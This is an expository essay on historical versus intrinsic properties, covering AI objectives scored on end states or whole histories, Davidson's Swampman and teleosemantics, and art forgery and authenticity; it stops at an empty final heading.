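# Historical versus intrinsic properties in AI goal specification

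## What makes a property historical?

A historical property is a property that a thing has because of its past. For example, two diplomas could be physically identical even though a university registrar issued one to a student who had passed her examinations and a forger printed the other last week. Only the first is an earned diploma, because of how it came to exist.

Many of the things people ask for are defined partly by their history, such as a degree that someone earned, a painting by a particular artist, or a confession that nobody forced. Anyone who gives such a goal to an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to turn it into an objective, and objectives often describe only the desired final state. Whether a description of the final state can capture the goal depends on what kind of property the goal involves. Philosophers developed ways of classifying properties for other purposes,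 and these apply well here.

### Lewis's duplicates

David Lewis's *Extrinsic Properties* (1983) distinguishes intrinsic properties, which a thing has because of how it is in itself, from extrinsic ones, which it has at least partly because of something else. His examples of intrinsic properties are shape, electric charge and internal structure. His extrinsic examples are being a brother, being in debt, being within three miles of Carfax (a crossroads in Oxford) and thinking of Vienna. Under Lewis's test, perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in extrinsic ones when their surroundings differ. Both diplomas are rectangular, and any duplicate of either would be too. Being earned is not intrinsic, because one diploma has that property and its duplicate lacks it.

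The duplicates have to match at a moment, not over their whole histories. If "the diploma" meant the sheet together with everything that ever happened to it, the afternoon it spent on the registrar's desk would be part of the thing, and a perfect duplicate would have to share that afternoon. To simplify his definition, Lewis supposed that things divide into temporal segments, so that last year's diploma is a separate object from today's. Peter Vallentyne's wording, one of several collected in Eddon's *Intrinsicality and Hyperintensionality* (2011), includes the restriction by making whether a thing has an intrinsic property at a time depend only on what the thing is like at that time.

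### Varying only the past

Many properties fail Lewis's test without being historical. Being the tallest person in a room is extrinsic, because an exact duplicate of the tallest woman might be in a room with taller people, but it doesn't depend on the past. The same is true of having an entry in a register. These are present relational properties, which a thing has because of its relations to other things now. Khalidi's *Etiological Kinds* makes this distinction for the categories that scientists use. The members of an etiological kind share a causal origin, history or trajectory, whereas many kinds that scientists define by function depend on present relations to other things.

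Under a stricter test, a property is historical if changing only the past, while keeping the object and its present surroundings exactly the same, can change whether the property applies. The tallest woman is still the tallest whatever happened yesterday, and a woman's name is in the register whether a clerk or an intruder entered it. But a diploma is not earned if its holder never took the examinations, even if the university's files and everyone's memories are just as they would be if she had.

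| Property | Can duplicates differ in it? | Can it change when only the past varies? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being rectangular | No | No | Intrinsic |
| Being the tallest in the room | Yes | No | Present relational |
| Having an entry in a register | Yes | No | Present relational |
| Being an earned diploma | Yes | Yes | Historical |

Only some of the extrinsic properties Lewis lists are historical under the stricter test. Being within three miles of Carfax depends only on the present. Being a brother is historical, at least in the biological sense, because it requires a common parent. Being in debt is also historical if a debt requires a loan or a purchase, not just a ledger entry. Thinking of Vienna is harder to classify, because philosophers disagree over whether a being with no past could think of anything.

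It is hard to vary a thing's history while holding its surroundings fixed. Slutsky (2001), in *Causally Inefficacious Moral Properties*, describes two farming societies in which everyone lies barely conscious and dying. In one, a small class of owners worked the labourers to collapse and then left without sharing their medicine or seed. In the other, farmers who shared everything lost their stores to fire and their crops to bad weather. To make the two scenes match, Slutsky stipulates that the owners' castle stood on the same spot as the other society's sheds, that both burned down, and that everyone has the same brain damage, so that no memories differ. He expects that many people would still see a moral difference.

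Slutsky also imagines two identical paintings with different pasts, each in the middle of an identical room. Someone holds a mirror up to the first painting, the mirror then cracks, and it shows a different image in front of the second. Slutsky attributes the difference to the crack, not to the paintings' pasts. On his view, historical properties have no causal power of their own, so what happens in front of a painting depends on its present physical state and the state of whatever faces it. He names two philosophers, Michael Tooley and J. L. Mackie, who seem to disagree. It is hard to see how a past difference that left nothing behind in the canvas or the room could alter the light that reaches a mirror. If Slutsky is right, examining the present cannot settle whether an object has a historical property when the past event left no trace, meaning no present effect from which someone could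 infer it.

People can still care about such properties. A bed in which George Washington slept may sell for more than an otherwise identical bed, and Sydney Shoemaker, whom Slutsky quotes, attributed this to the beliefs and interests of buyers and sellers.

If the laws of nature and a complete description of the present together determine the past, then two worlds with the same laws and identical presents must also have identical pasts. To compare worlds with the same present but different pasts, the test must then either let the laws differ or use a coarser description of the present. The coarser description is the relevant one in practice, because registries, auction houses and scoring programs don't record every particle.

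An older definition is close to this test but is both too broad and too narrow. Roderick Chisholm, as Lewis reports, called a property "rooted outside times at which it is had" if a thing can have it at a moment only if the thing also exists at some other moment, earlier or later. This includes properties that depend on the future, such as being about to win next year's election. It also excludes the genuineness of a banknote at the instant it comes into being, which depends on an earlier authorisation even though the note did not exist earlier.

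Khalidi distinguishes historical concepts that require a type of history from those that require one particular history. Igneous rocks share a type of origin, the cooling of magma or lava, which has occurred countless times in different places. The cosmic microwave background is radiation left over from the Big Bang, and radiation of the same frequency and temperature from another source would not count as part of it. Goals differ in the same way, since "a degree earned by examination" requires a type of history and "my grandmother's ring" requires a particular one. Many historical concepts also require present features. Members of a biological species typically share a loose cluster of features as well as their ancestors, and Khalidi calls such kinds hybrid. A diploma is also hybrid, because it must be a certain kind of document as well as have the right history.

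Philosophers sometimes disagree about whether a property is historical. Fischer and Ravizza (2012) argue in *Responsibility and History* that moral responsibility is essentially historical, partly because the past helps determine whether the process behind an action is the agent's own. Their opponents hold that two people who are alike in every present respect when they act are equally responsible.

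The definition of "intrinsic" is also disputed. Lewis's test is circular, as he pointed out, because perfect duplicates just are things with the same intrinsic properties. He later defined duplicates in terms of a privileged class of "perfectly natural" properties. Eddon objects that this definition misclassifies some properties, such as being David Lewis, which it makes extrinsic because a duplicate of Lewis would be somebody else. Vallentyne suggested that if a thing could not have had any other origin, its origin might reasonably count as intrinsic, but Francescotti replies in *Intrinsic/Extrinsic* that some of a thing's essential features are extrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) remarks that most philosophical applications of the distinction do not depend on its precise analysis. The diploma example doesn't either, because the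 stricter test holds the whole present fixed and so works wherever the boundary of the intrinsic falls.

### Goals, end states and histories

"Get me a diploma" can express different goals. A set designer who needs a prop wants a sheet of paper that looks right on camera, which is a goal about the object's intrinsic state. A job applicant whose prospective employer checks only the university's register may want the register to show her name, which is a goal about the present state of the wider world. A student who wants to have graduated wants a certain history to have taken place, including courses, examinations and a decision by examiners.

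Computer scientists have a compact vocabulary for the pursuit of goals. An objective is a rule that gives outcomes a numerical score. An optimizer is a system that searches for the plan with the highest score under a given objective; a route planner that looks for the shortest drive is a simple one. The end state is the condition of the world, or of the part an evaluator describes, when the plan is finished. The history is the whole sequence of states and actions that leads to it. For a plan of $T$ steps,

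$$h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}, s_T),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action taken there. A score on the end state alone has the form $u(s_T)$, and a score on the whole history has the form $U(h)$.

Both ways of scoring have precedents. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (2022) defines utility on single worlds, giving each a number between −1 and 1. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) defines value on whole system histories and separates what happened from what the agent could observe. That separation matters for origin because if a forger swapped the diploma while nobody was looking, the swap is part of the system's history but may be missing from the observations.

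Scoring histories can be rational. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, the possible outcomes can be given numerical scores whose expected values rank the gambles in the same order. The theorem does not specify what the outcomes must be. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) takes whole trajectories as the outcomes and notes that the theorem then applies without additional assumptions and permits every ordering of them. But each trajectory is then a separate item, so the score of one gives no information about the score of another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats an agent's history of actions and observations as the most general definition of an outcome, on the grounds that the agent has no other information about the results of its choices.

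Any score on end states can be written as a score on histories by setting $U(h) = u(s_T)$, but some scores on histories cannot be written as scores on end states. Suppose a person earns a diploma by passing an exam in history $h_1$ and has one forged in history $h_2$, and both histories finish in the same state $s_T$, with the same diploma on the wall and the same entry in the register. Someone who wants an earned diploma has $U(h_1) > U(h_2)$. No function $u$ of the end state can reproduce that ranking, because an optimizer using $u$ gives both plans the same score, $u(s_T)$.

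The ranking also has to compare plans with different pasts on a common scale. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that preferences stated separately for each history are hard to compare this way without additional structure. For example, one rule for what to do after an honest year of study and another for what to do after a forgery do not determine whether the honest year was better.

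### When the past is only evidence

Not every goal that mentions the past needs $U(h)$. A diner who orders a wine from a good year usually wants the taste, and she treats the vintage as evidence of it. An exact duplicate made last month in a laboratory would give her everything she cared about. Another diner orders the same bottle because the grapes ripened in the summer his daughter was born, so the duplicate would not satisfy him. History is evidential for the first diner, because it helps her judge something about the present, and constitutive for the second, because it is part of what he means by the wine he wants.

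*The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds*, a commentary on Khalidi's work, applies the same distinction to concepts in the mind. If changing the thinker's causal history while holding everything in the head fixed makes a mental state present or absent, then history helps determine which state it is. Facts about other times can also be evidence of a present mental state without helping to determine which state it is. In the commentary's example, a child will almost certainly have a rich concept of an animal before long, which is some evidence that she already has a version of it, but having that future is not part of what it is to have the concept.

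An object's present features can also be evidence of its past. Almost all freshly fallen meteorites have a fusion crust, a layer one to three millimetres thick that forms as the surface melts and resolidifies in the atmosphere. A geologist who finds the crust can infer that the rock came from space. But the crust is only a trace of the fall, and using a blowtorch to give a quarry stone a convincing crust would not make it a meteorite.

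Khalidi separates this interest in reconstructing the past from an interest in authenticity. To count as law, a text must have come from the proper authority or through the correct procedure. People who check this want to know whether the text is genuine, and are seldom curious about parliamentary history for its own sake. A judge cannot tell whether a statute is in force from how well it is drafted, whereas a diner who cares about taste can ignore the label and try the wine.

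## Does a being without a past have thoughts?

Whether thinking is a historical property is much harder to decide than whether being an earned diploma is one. The best-known test case comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1987 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves exactly as Davidson did, and nobody can tell the difference. It leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and return their greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on the philosophy of language.

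Davidson still thought Swampman differed from him. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them. It can't know their names or remember the house. It doesn't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because it never learned the sound in a setting that would give the sound that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson could not see how the replica could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts. He did not rule out thought in accidental or artificial beings, and added in a footnote that Swampman simply needs time to acquire a causal history.

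Davidson's reason was that, in basic cases, the meaning of a person's words depends on the kinds of things that have caused her to apply them. If seeing the moon, and nothing else, causes someone to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". People can learn the word without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson believed that all thought and language must ultimately depend on direct contact of this kind. He also drew on Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but is chemically different. A woman on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth can both truly say "here's a glass of water", but they are talking about different liquids.

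The argument about Swampman then runs as follows:

1. Words and thoughts are about things only if they rest on a history of causal contact between the thinker and the world.
2. At the moment of its creation, Swampman has no such history.
3. So at that moment its words mean nothing and it has no thoughts.

The second premise is part of the story, so the argument depends on the first. Twin Earth gives the first premise only limited support. The two women have different histories and mean different things, which suggests that history helps to settle which of two liquids a word is about. It doesn't follow that a word with no history is about nothing. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* makes this objection, arguing that lacking a causal history need not be the same as having a causal history with nothing.

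### Sunburn

Davidson argued that a thought can depend on past events outside the thinker and still be in the thinker's head. He compared thoughts with sunburn, which requires the sun but is still a condition of the skin. If the sun burns one person and a lamp burns another, their skin can be indistinguishable, but only the first person is sunburned. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires are likewise present states of the body that people identify partly by what caused them.

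A specialist who can examine only the skin can't tell whether it is sunburned, because a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. Davidson suggested the word "sunnishburn" for the same condition whatever its cause, and the specialist can diagnose that by looking. Sunburn is a historical concept, and sunnishburn is its closest ahistorical counterpart. Other concepts, such as remembering, have ahistorical counterparts too. Swampman doesn't remember Davidson's house, but it is in the state common to remembering the house and only seeming to remember it.

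Davidson thought that people usually know what they think without investigating their own history, whereas the specialist has to investigate the skin's history to identify sunburn. He argued that this is because a speaker's words get their meaning from whatever she regularly applies them to, so she can't be wrong most of the time about what she means. The sunburn example shows that a state can be inside a person and still get its name from its history. We would need a separate argument to show whether the word "belief" also depends on history in this way.

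### Remembering, recognising and being a widow

Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, points out that Davidson moves from undisputed claims to widely disputed ones without saying so. Swampman does not recognise anyone, know anyone's name or remember anything from before its creation. Remembering and recognising are ways of knowing that require earlier contact, which Swampman never had. Philosophers who credit Swampman with thoughts accept this. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* grants that Swampman could not recognise things, and Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, sets such "historically inflected" capacities aside before arguing that Swampman has thoughts.

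Social and family relations depend just as clearly on history. An exact duplicate of a widow is not a widow, however real her grief seems, because she never had a spouse who died. Swampman likewise has no birthday, parents or native language.

Ludwig argues that the disputed claims don't follow from these. A man who has forgotten where he lives can ask a passer-by the way to his house, so he still means house by "house". Swampman never learned the word, but if learning a word requires consciously working out its meaning, people learned few of their words that way. If it requires only a causal process that leaves a speaker disposed to use the word correctly, Swampman "is no worse off than the rest of us". Davidson would presumably reply that houses have to play a part in the process, but this reply needs a reason, and the most detailed ones come from theories that tie thought to biology.

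### What a mental state is for

The content of a mental state is what it is about. Teleosemantic theories hold that content depends on biological function, and the main reason for proposing them is to explain error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If a mental state were about whatever causes it, this one would be partly about paper, and the observer would have made no mistake. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever misperceive anything. A theory of content therefore has to separate what a state is about from what merely causes it.

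Functions provide a way to do this. Most of these theorists hold that the function of a part is what selection favoured it for. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but only the pumping helped ancestors to survive and so helps explain why animals have hearts. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier glands were selected for doing so. Since a part can fail at its function, a mental state can be false. Several theorists count learning, as well as evolution, as a kind of selection.

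Fred Dretske's account of representation starts with indication. One event indicates another if, in the right surroundings, the first never happens without the second. A ringing doorbell, for example, indicates a visitor on a street where only visitors ring. Indication leaves no room for error, but representations can be wrong, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It acquires that function when evolution or learning recruits it to control movement because of what it indicates. After that, it can occur when what it represents is absent, and so be false.

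Dretske saw that it can be hard to say what a state has the function of indicating. Certain ocean bacteria that live where there is no oxygen contain tiny magnets, which align with magnetic north and so lead them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a natural mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske's first response was to require learning. If a creature can always learn new ways to detect the same thing, its state can't have the function of indicating any fixed list of cues. He later dropped learning as a condition for having content at all.

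Ruth Millikan and David Papineau base a state's content on how the organism uses the state. *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau, 2022) describes one system that produces a state $R$ and a second system that responds to it with behaviour $B$. The content of $R$ is the condition $C$ under which $B$ fulfils the second system's function. In a frog, a signal from the eye makes the tongue shoot out in a certain direction. The tongue-snapping system's function is to catch insects, which it can do only if an insect is there, so the signal means that an insect is there. Karen Neander bases content on the system that produces the signal. Selection favoured a visual system that responds to small, dark, moving things, and that system can't detect food value, so on her account the signal is about something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving object that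 isn't an insect has misrepresented the object on Papineau's account but not on Neander's.

Neither account would give content to the signal in a frog that lightning had just assembled. The signal and the flick of the tongue would be the same as in an ordinary frog, but selection would not have given them a function.

Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, applies this to Swampman. She had published her own version of the case in 1984, in which randomly moving molecules happen to form a person's exact double. Davidson was concerned that the replica had never learned anything, whereas Millikan was mainly concerned that it had not evolved. None of its organs are adaptations, so nothing settles what its brain is supposed to do or what counts as using it correctly or incorrectly. Millikan concludes that Swampman thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so does not think.

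Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates the reasoning with a man who has a heart attack just as a replica of him forms, also clutching its chest. Something is wrong with the man, but on the teleosemantic view nothing is wrong with the replica, because no process gave its "heart" a function it could fail to perform. This is hard to accept from a medical standpoint. Louise Antony, whom Richmond cites, observed that a cancer specialist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas.

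### The case for the duplicate

Internalists, as Ludwig defines them, deny that a thinker's relations to other things help determine what her thoughts are about. To argue against Davidson that Swampman has thoughts, they must also claim that physical make-up determines thought, so that a physical duplicate is a mental duplicate. That claim is attractive because whatever happened in Davidson's brain when he weighed a decision or followed an argument can also happen in Swampman's, even though Swampman has no past.

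Even on this view, a duplicate's thoughts can't all match the original's. When a duplicate thinks "I am tired", the thought is about the duplicate, not the original. If it thinks of "the man I met last Friday", it is thinking of nobody. Ludwig argues from his own point of view that the other thoughts would match, by supposing that he came into existence at the end of his article's first sentence. He would be wrong to believe that someone had invited him to write it, and that he had a wife, parents and a training in philosophy. But he can describe in detail what he would be thinking, and finds nothing incoherent in the description.

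Ludwig claims only that this shows a thinking duplicate is possible. He thinks whether one would actually think is an empirical question that philosophy can't answer. Papineau would dispute even the claim of possibility, since people can also imagine a liquid just like water that isn't H₂O, and such a liquid would not be water.

Jerry Fodor gave a different argument that Swampman has thoughts. He argued that a thought is about, roughly, what would cause it in nearby possible worlds. Water would cause Swampman's "water" thoughts, so they are about water even though no water has caused one yet. On this theory actual history doesn't matter, because Swampman has all of Davidson's dispositions.

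Millikan replies that dispositions respond to too many things to determine what a thought is about. Swampman might also think "my wife" on seeing his wife's sister in the garden, or "rabbit" on seeing a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland. Counting only what happens in normal conditions could exclude these cases, but normal conditions for humans are the ones humans have lived in, and normal conditions for one person's perception depend on how she trained it. Swampman has no species and no training. Millikan admits that she is partly shifting the burden of proof by challenging her opponents to say which possible circumstances count. Her objection is serious, but it doesn't prove that they can't answer without appealing to history.

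Papineau concedes that it seems odd at first sight to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in. He defends the role of history by comparing representation with water. People recognised water by its look and taste long before chemists discovered what it was. In the same way, he argues, people recognise representation by how it guides behaviour, and science has found that a history of selection underlies it. Peter Schulte objects that the comparison fails because being H₂O explains how water behaves, whereas a mental state's present behaviour depends on its present structure, which Swampman shares.

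Papineau answers that the real nature of a kind has to explain why its members' features occur together, but need not explain how each member works. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop, because similar selective pressures shaped them separately. Systems that represent the world also evolved many times, and they share features such as identifying an object from many angles and adjusting through learning. Papineau thinks common selection explains why these features occur together and is therefore the real nature of representation. He concludes that Swampman definitely would not represent. As he says, the argument depends on swampmen being imaginary. If many existed, scientists could not have found that everything that represents has a history of selection.

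Richmond starts from what scientists use the concept of representation to explain. He imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Each laboratory studies how its subject navigates, remembers patterns and tells objects apart. The two laboratories' models would predict behaviour equally well and be equally useful in medicine. Richmond argues that if these explanations succeed just as well without a history of selection, they don't rely on it, and scientists should not define representation by it. He allows that history matters to other questions, such as how a brain evolved.

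Papineau wants to know why similar systems recur across the animal kingdom, and evolution is an essential part of that answer. Richmond, however, wants to know how one creature finds its way home, and the replica's brain is enough to explain that.

### Davidson against Davidson

Davidson's own account of interpretation also seems to favour Swampman. He asked how someone could understand a completely unfamiliar language using only what its speakers said and the circumstances in which they said it. This interpreter matches sentences to the events that prompt them, and assumes that speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them. Davidson held that nobody can mean something other people could not work out. In another essay, about two people with no common language, he remarked that the speaker's past social situation "is irrelevant".

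Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig argue that Davidson's standard for meaning conflicts with his verdict on Swampman. Swampman is disposed to say just what Davidson would in the same circumstances, so an interpreter would succeed equally well with either. By that standard, Swampman's words have meaning. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) accepts the criticism and holds that the conflict goes deeper, because the thought experiment brings together two incompatible accounts of meaning. Both tie the meaning of a word to how suitable people respond to it. One account uses responses that people could have, which are available for Swampman's words from the start, while the other uses responses that people have actually had, which Swampman's words initially lack.

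Davidson's defenders could say that interpretation takes time, and that by the time an interpreter has enough evidence, Swampman has a short history with water and houses. This limits the conflict to Swampman's first moments but doesn't remove it, because Swampman has all his dispositions from the start.

### How soon could Swampman mean something?

*Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* tries to close the remaining gap by appealing to future usage. Interpreters routinely use what people say later to work out what they meant earlier, and they assume that meanings stay constant unless something counts against it. Swampman will go on to apply "water" to water, and it has no past usage that conflicts with this, so the word can mean water now. If Davidson's counterpart on Twin Earth suddenly moved to Earth, he would also apply the word to water, but his past usage would conflict with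 this and take priority. On this proposal, a being's past helps determine what it means if it has one, but a being without a past can still have thoughts.

The proposal has limits. A replica that appeared 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet would never have contact with the city of Berkeley, so it could not think about Berkeley. It might still think about toasters, because what makes something a toaster is mostly what it does.

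Lalor keeps the teleosemantic requirement and argues that Swampman meets it almost at once. Suppose Davidson was about to wave away a fly, so Swampman's hand starts to move. Swampman will keep waving only if there is a fly for it to see. As its eyes follow the fly, feedback from the surroundings reinforces the brain states that control the movement. The same happens when the edges of a tree come into focus after a few eye movements. The match between brain activity and real edges now helps cause the structures involved to stay in use, and Lalor thinks this is enough to give them a function. On this view, Swampman would have no contentful thoughts if it were moved instantly from planet to planet before it could finish a single act of perception.

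Lalor says that Millikan and Neander think Swampman could only appear to learn, because learning can't begin without basic perceptual abilities that evolved. Their position is stricter than Davidson's, since he expected Swampman to think eventually. One weakness of Lalor's own account is that selection usually means some alternatives do worse and disappear, whereas Swampman's brain gets everything right on the first attempt.

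### What the case can test

Swampman can test any concept that might be historical. Weight and shape carry over from Davidson to the replica, while remembering, recognising and being sunburned do not. The original story is an imperfect test because the replica appears where the tree stood, so its surroundings differ slightly from Davidson's. *Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* treats this difference in place as ruining the thought experiment. But the story is easy to fix, and Ludwig also considers a duplicate that replaces the original on the spot, so that the surroundings match.

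Philosophers disagree about whether Swampman has beliefs and whether his words mean anything. Fodor thought it obvious that Swampman believes water is wet. Ludwig has no clear intuition either way, and teleosemanticists doubt that intuitions about such a strange case provide much evidence.

Millikan argues that the dispute isn't merely verbal. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs have a common ancestry and similar pressures keep them alike. Psychologists can generalise about people for the same reason. Swampman resembles Davidson because their bodies have the same structure, but it has no common ancestry connecting it to the rest of humanity. This is a good reason for psychologists who study the species to use a historical concept of belief, but it doesn't apply to Richmond's laboratories, which study how a single brain works.

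We could extend Davidson's treatment of sunburn to belief by using one word for states that have the right history and another for whatever Davidson and Swampman have in common. Both sides could then agree on everything that happened in the swamp and still disagree about which of these the ordinary word "belief" refers to.

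## Why is a perfect forgery or an unauthorised banknote not genuine?

Philosophers disagree about whether a duplicate of Davidson would have thoughts, but everyone accepts that a duplicate of a Vermeer would not be a Vermeer. A painting is a Vermeer only if Johannes Vermeer painted it. The dispute is over why this should matter when the two canvases look exactly alike. Banknotes raise a similar but more practical question. In 1925 a swindler obtained 580,000 notes from the Bank of Portugal's own printer, made with the bank's plates. He and his associates put more than 200,000 of them into circulation before anyone could prove that something was wrong.

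### Paintings and poems

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed that forgery is a problem in some arts and not in others. A flawless copy of a poem is as good a text of the poem as any other, but a flawless copy of a painting is only a copy. Terrone (2018), in *Appearance and History*, quotes Goodman's definition from *Languages of Art* (1968): a work is autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine". Paintings and carved statues are autographic. Goodman called all other works, including poems, novels and scored music, allographic.

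An autographic work can exist in many copies. A printmaker can take a hundred genuine impressions from an etched plate, but an impression from somebody else's careful copy of that plate is not genuine. Goodman's reason was that tiny differences between two prints may always escape notice, and nobody can dismiss any of them as unimportant. We can therefore establish that a print is genuine only by finding out whether it came from the right plate.

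Whether a copy of a text is genuine depends only on its spelling. Goodman called a system of symbols like the alphabet a notation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005) explains, each mark in such a system belongs to at most one character, and a reader can in principle always work out which. An "a" in one typeface can therefore replace an "a" in another, and the thickness of the ink doesn't change which poem is on the page. Painting has no such alphabet, so any difference in the thickness or shade of a brushstroke might matter.

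Several philosophers have objected that history matters for poems too. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a twentieth-century writer named Pierre Menard sets out to compose, without copying, pages that match *Don Quixote* word for word. Flint Schier argued that if Menard had succeeded, he would have produced a work by a modern symbolist poet, not Cervantes's novel. Jerrold Levinson and Gregory Currie reached the same conclusion about art in general. If they are right, every work is autographic, so Goodman's distinction does not divide works into two kinds.

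Terrone answers by distinguishing the history of a work from the history of a copy. Cervantes's novel and Menard's may be different works, but a reader who owns only Menard's book can still use it to read Cervantes. The book contains every word she needs, and she can look up in an encyclopedia when Cervantes lived and what he was responding to. She couldn't do the same with a replica of Piero della Francesca's *Flagellation*, because the replica might differ from the original in some way she had missed.

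This preserves the distinction, but it seems to make a painting's history matter only as evidence of its visible features. On Terrone's account, people need a painting with the right history because only that history guarantees that it has all the right visible features. If they knew that a replica matched the original atom for atom, they would already have that guarantee and would need some other reason to prefer the original.

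### Two pictures that look the same

Goodman tried to give such a reason. He imagined a viewer who can't tell two pictures apart, although laboratory tests have shown that one is original and the other forged. He held that the pictures already differ aesthetically for her, because she has grounds to think there is a difference she could learn to see. Looking at them now trains her to see it, and she will look for different things and make different comparisons in front of each picture. Goodman did not claim that the forgery was the worse picture. Irvin (2007) points out in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* that Goodman's argument implies a known forgery can be useful, because it makes people look harder.

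In the 1930s, for example, the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren passed off his own paintings as undiscovered Vermeers, and leading experts accepted them. While they did, people judged what a Vermeer looked like from a group of pictures that included van Meegeren's. Once historians grouped his pictures separately, the differences between them and real Vermeers became plain, and today even amateurs can see them.

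Many people nevertheless think that what matters in a painting must be visible. Hopkins, in *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*, calls the strict version of this view manifestationism and builds it from two principles. First, an aesthetic feature must make a difference to someone's experience of the work. Second, a feature can make that difference only if the person can distinguish things that have it from things that don't. Together, these principles imply that two pictures can't differ aesthetically if nobody could ever tell them apart. Originality would then not be an aesthetic feature of a painting, since an original and its duplicate can differ in originality while looking the same.

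Hopkins keeps the first principle and rejects the second, using an example from Kendall Walton. Walton imagined a society that makes no paintings but does make "guernicas", reliefs that share the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but protrude from the wall in different ways. Picasso's picture, which looks violent and disturbing to us, might look cold or bland to members of that society, who would see it as a completely flat guernica. So the look of an object depends partly on what the viewer compares it with. For the same reason, two indistinguishable objects can look different, even to someone who would not notice if they were swapped.

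But a change in how something looks or sounds need not reveal anything about it. A comedian can get an audience to hear silly English sentences in an Italian aria without teaching them anything about the aria. Goodman justified the new way of looking by saying it could lead to discoveries. That justification works for van Meegeren's pictures, which did differ from Vermeer's, but a perfect duplicate has no differences to discover. Hopkins concludes that Goodman had no good answer for perfect duplicates.

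Hopkins's own answer is that a way of seeing a picture is correct if it matches the facts about the picture. A viewer can see a painting as ground-breaking by seeing it against the more conventional work that came before it. If she has the same experience of a duplicate, she is mistaken, because the duplicate broke no ground. The two therefore differ aesthetically even if nobody could ever tell them apart. Hopkins admits that he has not proved that people can have such experiences. He also considers the objection that the viewer would be right about the original only by luck, since she would have reacted to the duplicate in the same way. She could remove the luck by checking where the picture came from, but then she would be relying on documents rather than her eyes.

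### What a forgery misrepresents

The manifestationist's opponents still have to say what the duplicate lacks. In 1965, when many critics judged art by appearance alone, Alfred Lessing agreed with them that being a forgery makes no difference to a picture's aesthetic value. He thought a forgery's fault was its lack of originality. A twentieth-century picture in Vermeer's style adds nothing new to the history of art. It also lacks what Lessing called artistic integrity, because its style does not belong to the period when it was painted.

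Irvin tests the point about integrity with two examples. If Georges Braque had sold some of his own Cubist paintings as Picassos, he would have been a forger, even though their style and date would have matched Picasso's work. The artists Komar and Melamid work openly in the styles of earlier periods but aren't forgers. The Braque example also counts against the appeal to originality, because Braque's Cubism was as new as Picasso's and the only thing wrong with the paintings would have been the claim that Picasso painted them.

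Irvin adopts Michael Wreen's definition of forgery, under which a forged Vermeer is a thing that isn't a Vermeer but that somebody presents as one in order to deceive. Art students have always copied paintings for practice, and dealers have sometimes sold the copies as originals. Such a copy becomes a forgery when someone lies about what it is, even though the canvas hasn't changed.

Denis Dutton argued in 1983 that a forgery misrepresents an achievement. He regarded a work of art as the end of a performance in which an artist solves problems and overcomes obstacles with the materials available. We can't judge the performance without knowing what obstacles the artist faced. Van Meegeren could study the finished style that Vermeer had to develop. A forger therefore cheats much like an athlete who secretly takes drugs. Dutton's account also covers the perfect duplicate, because two people can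 produce identical surfaces through very different achievements.

Irvin objects that admiration for an artist need not carry over to the work. In her example, a painter who is losing her sight works through a small magnifying glass and has to remember the rest of the canvas. Two passages of the finished picture don't quite match in style. Her way of working explains the mismatch, and viewers may blame her less for it, but it is still a flaw. The example is a good reason not to judge a painting's merit by how hard it was to make. It doesn't count against Dutton's description of what a forger misrepresents. A collector who wants a Vermeer may well want something that Vermeer achieved, whatever its merit.

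Irvin thinks a forgery does its worst damage to people's understanding of other art. People learn to judge art by relying on artists and critics they have reason to trust. If they admire Vermeer and find an unfamiliar feature in a painting they believe is his, they will try to see its value and may look for it elsewhere. The figures in van Meegeren's *Supper at Emmaus* have deep-set, hollow eyes like those in photographs of 1930s celebrities. Critics of the time liked the look without recognising that it belonged to their own period, and it became part of what they thought Vermeer had done. Van Meegeren also forged Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch, so all three painters seemed to share features that actually came from him. Taking the forgeries down does not undo these mistakes, and Irvin recommends that historians continue to study these paintings.

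This harm depends on the forger getting something wrong. An atom-for-atom duplicate of a real Vermeer would not mislead anyone about how Vermeer painted eyes, although it might suggest that he painted the same picture twice. Irvin's argument explains why undetected imitations are dangerous, but Dutton's better explains what a perfect duplicate lacks. Experiments can test how much people actually prefer an original to an exact duplicate.

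### The Bank of Portugal's unauthorised notes

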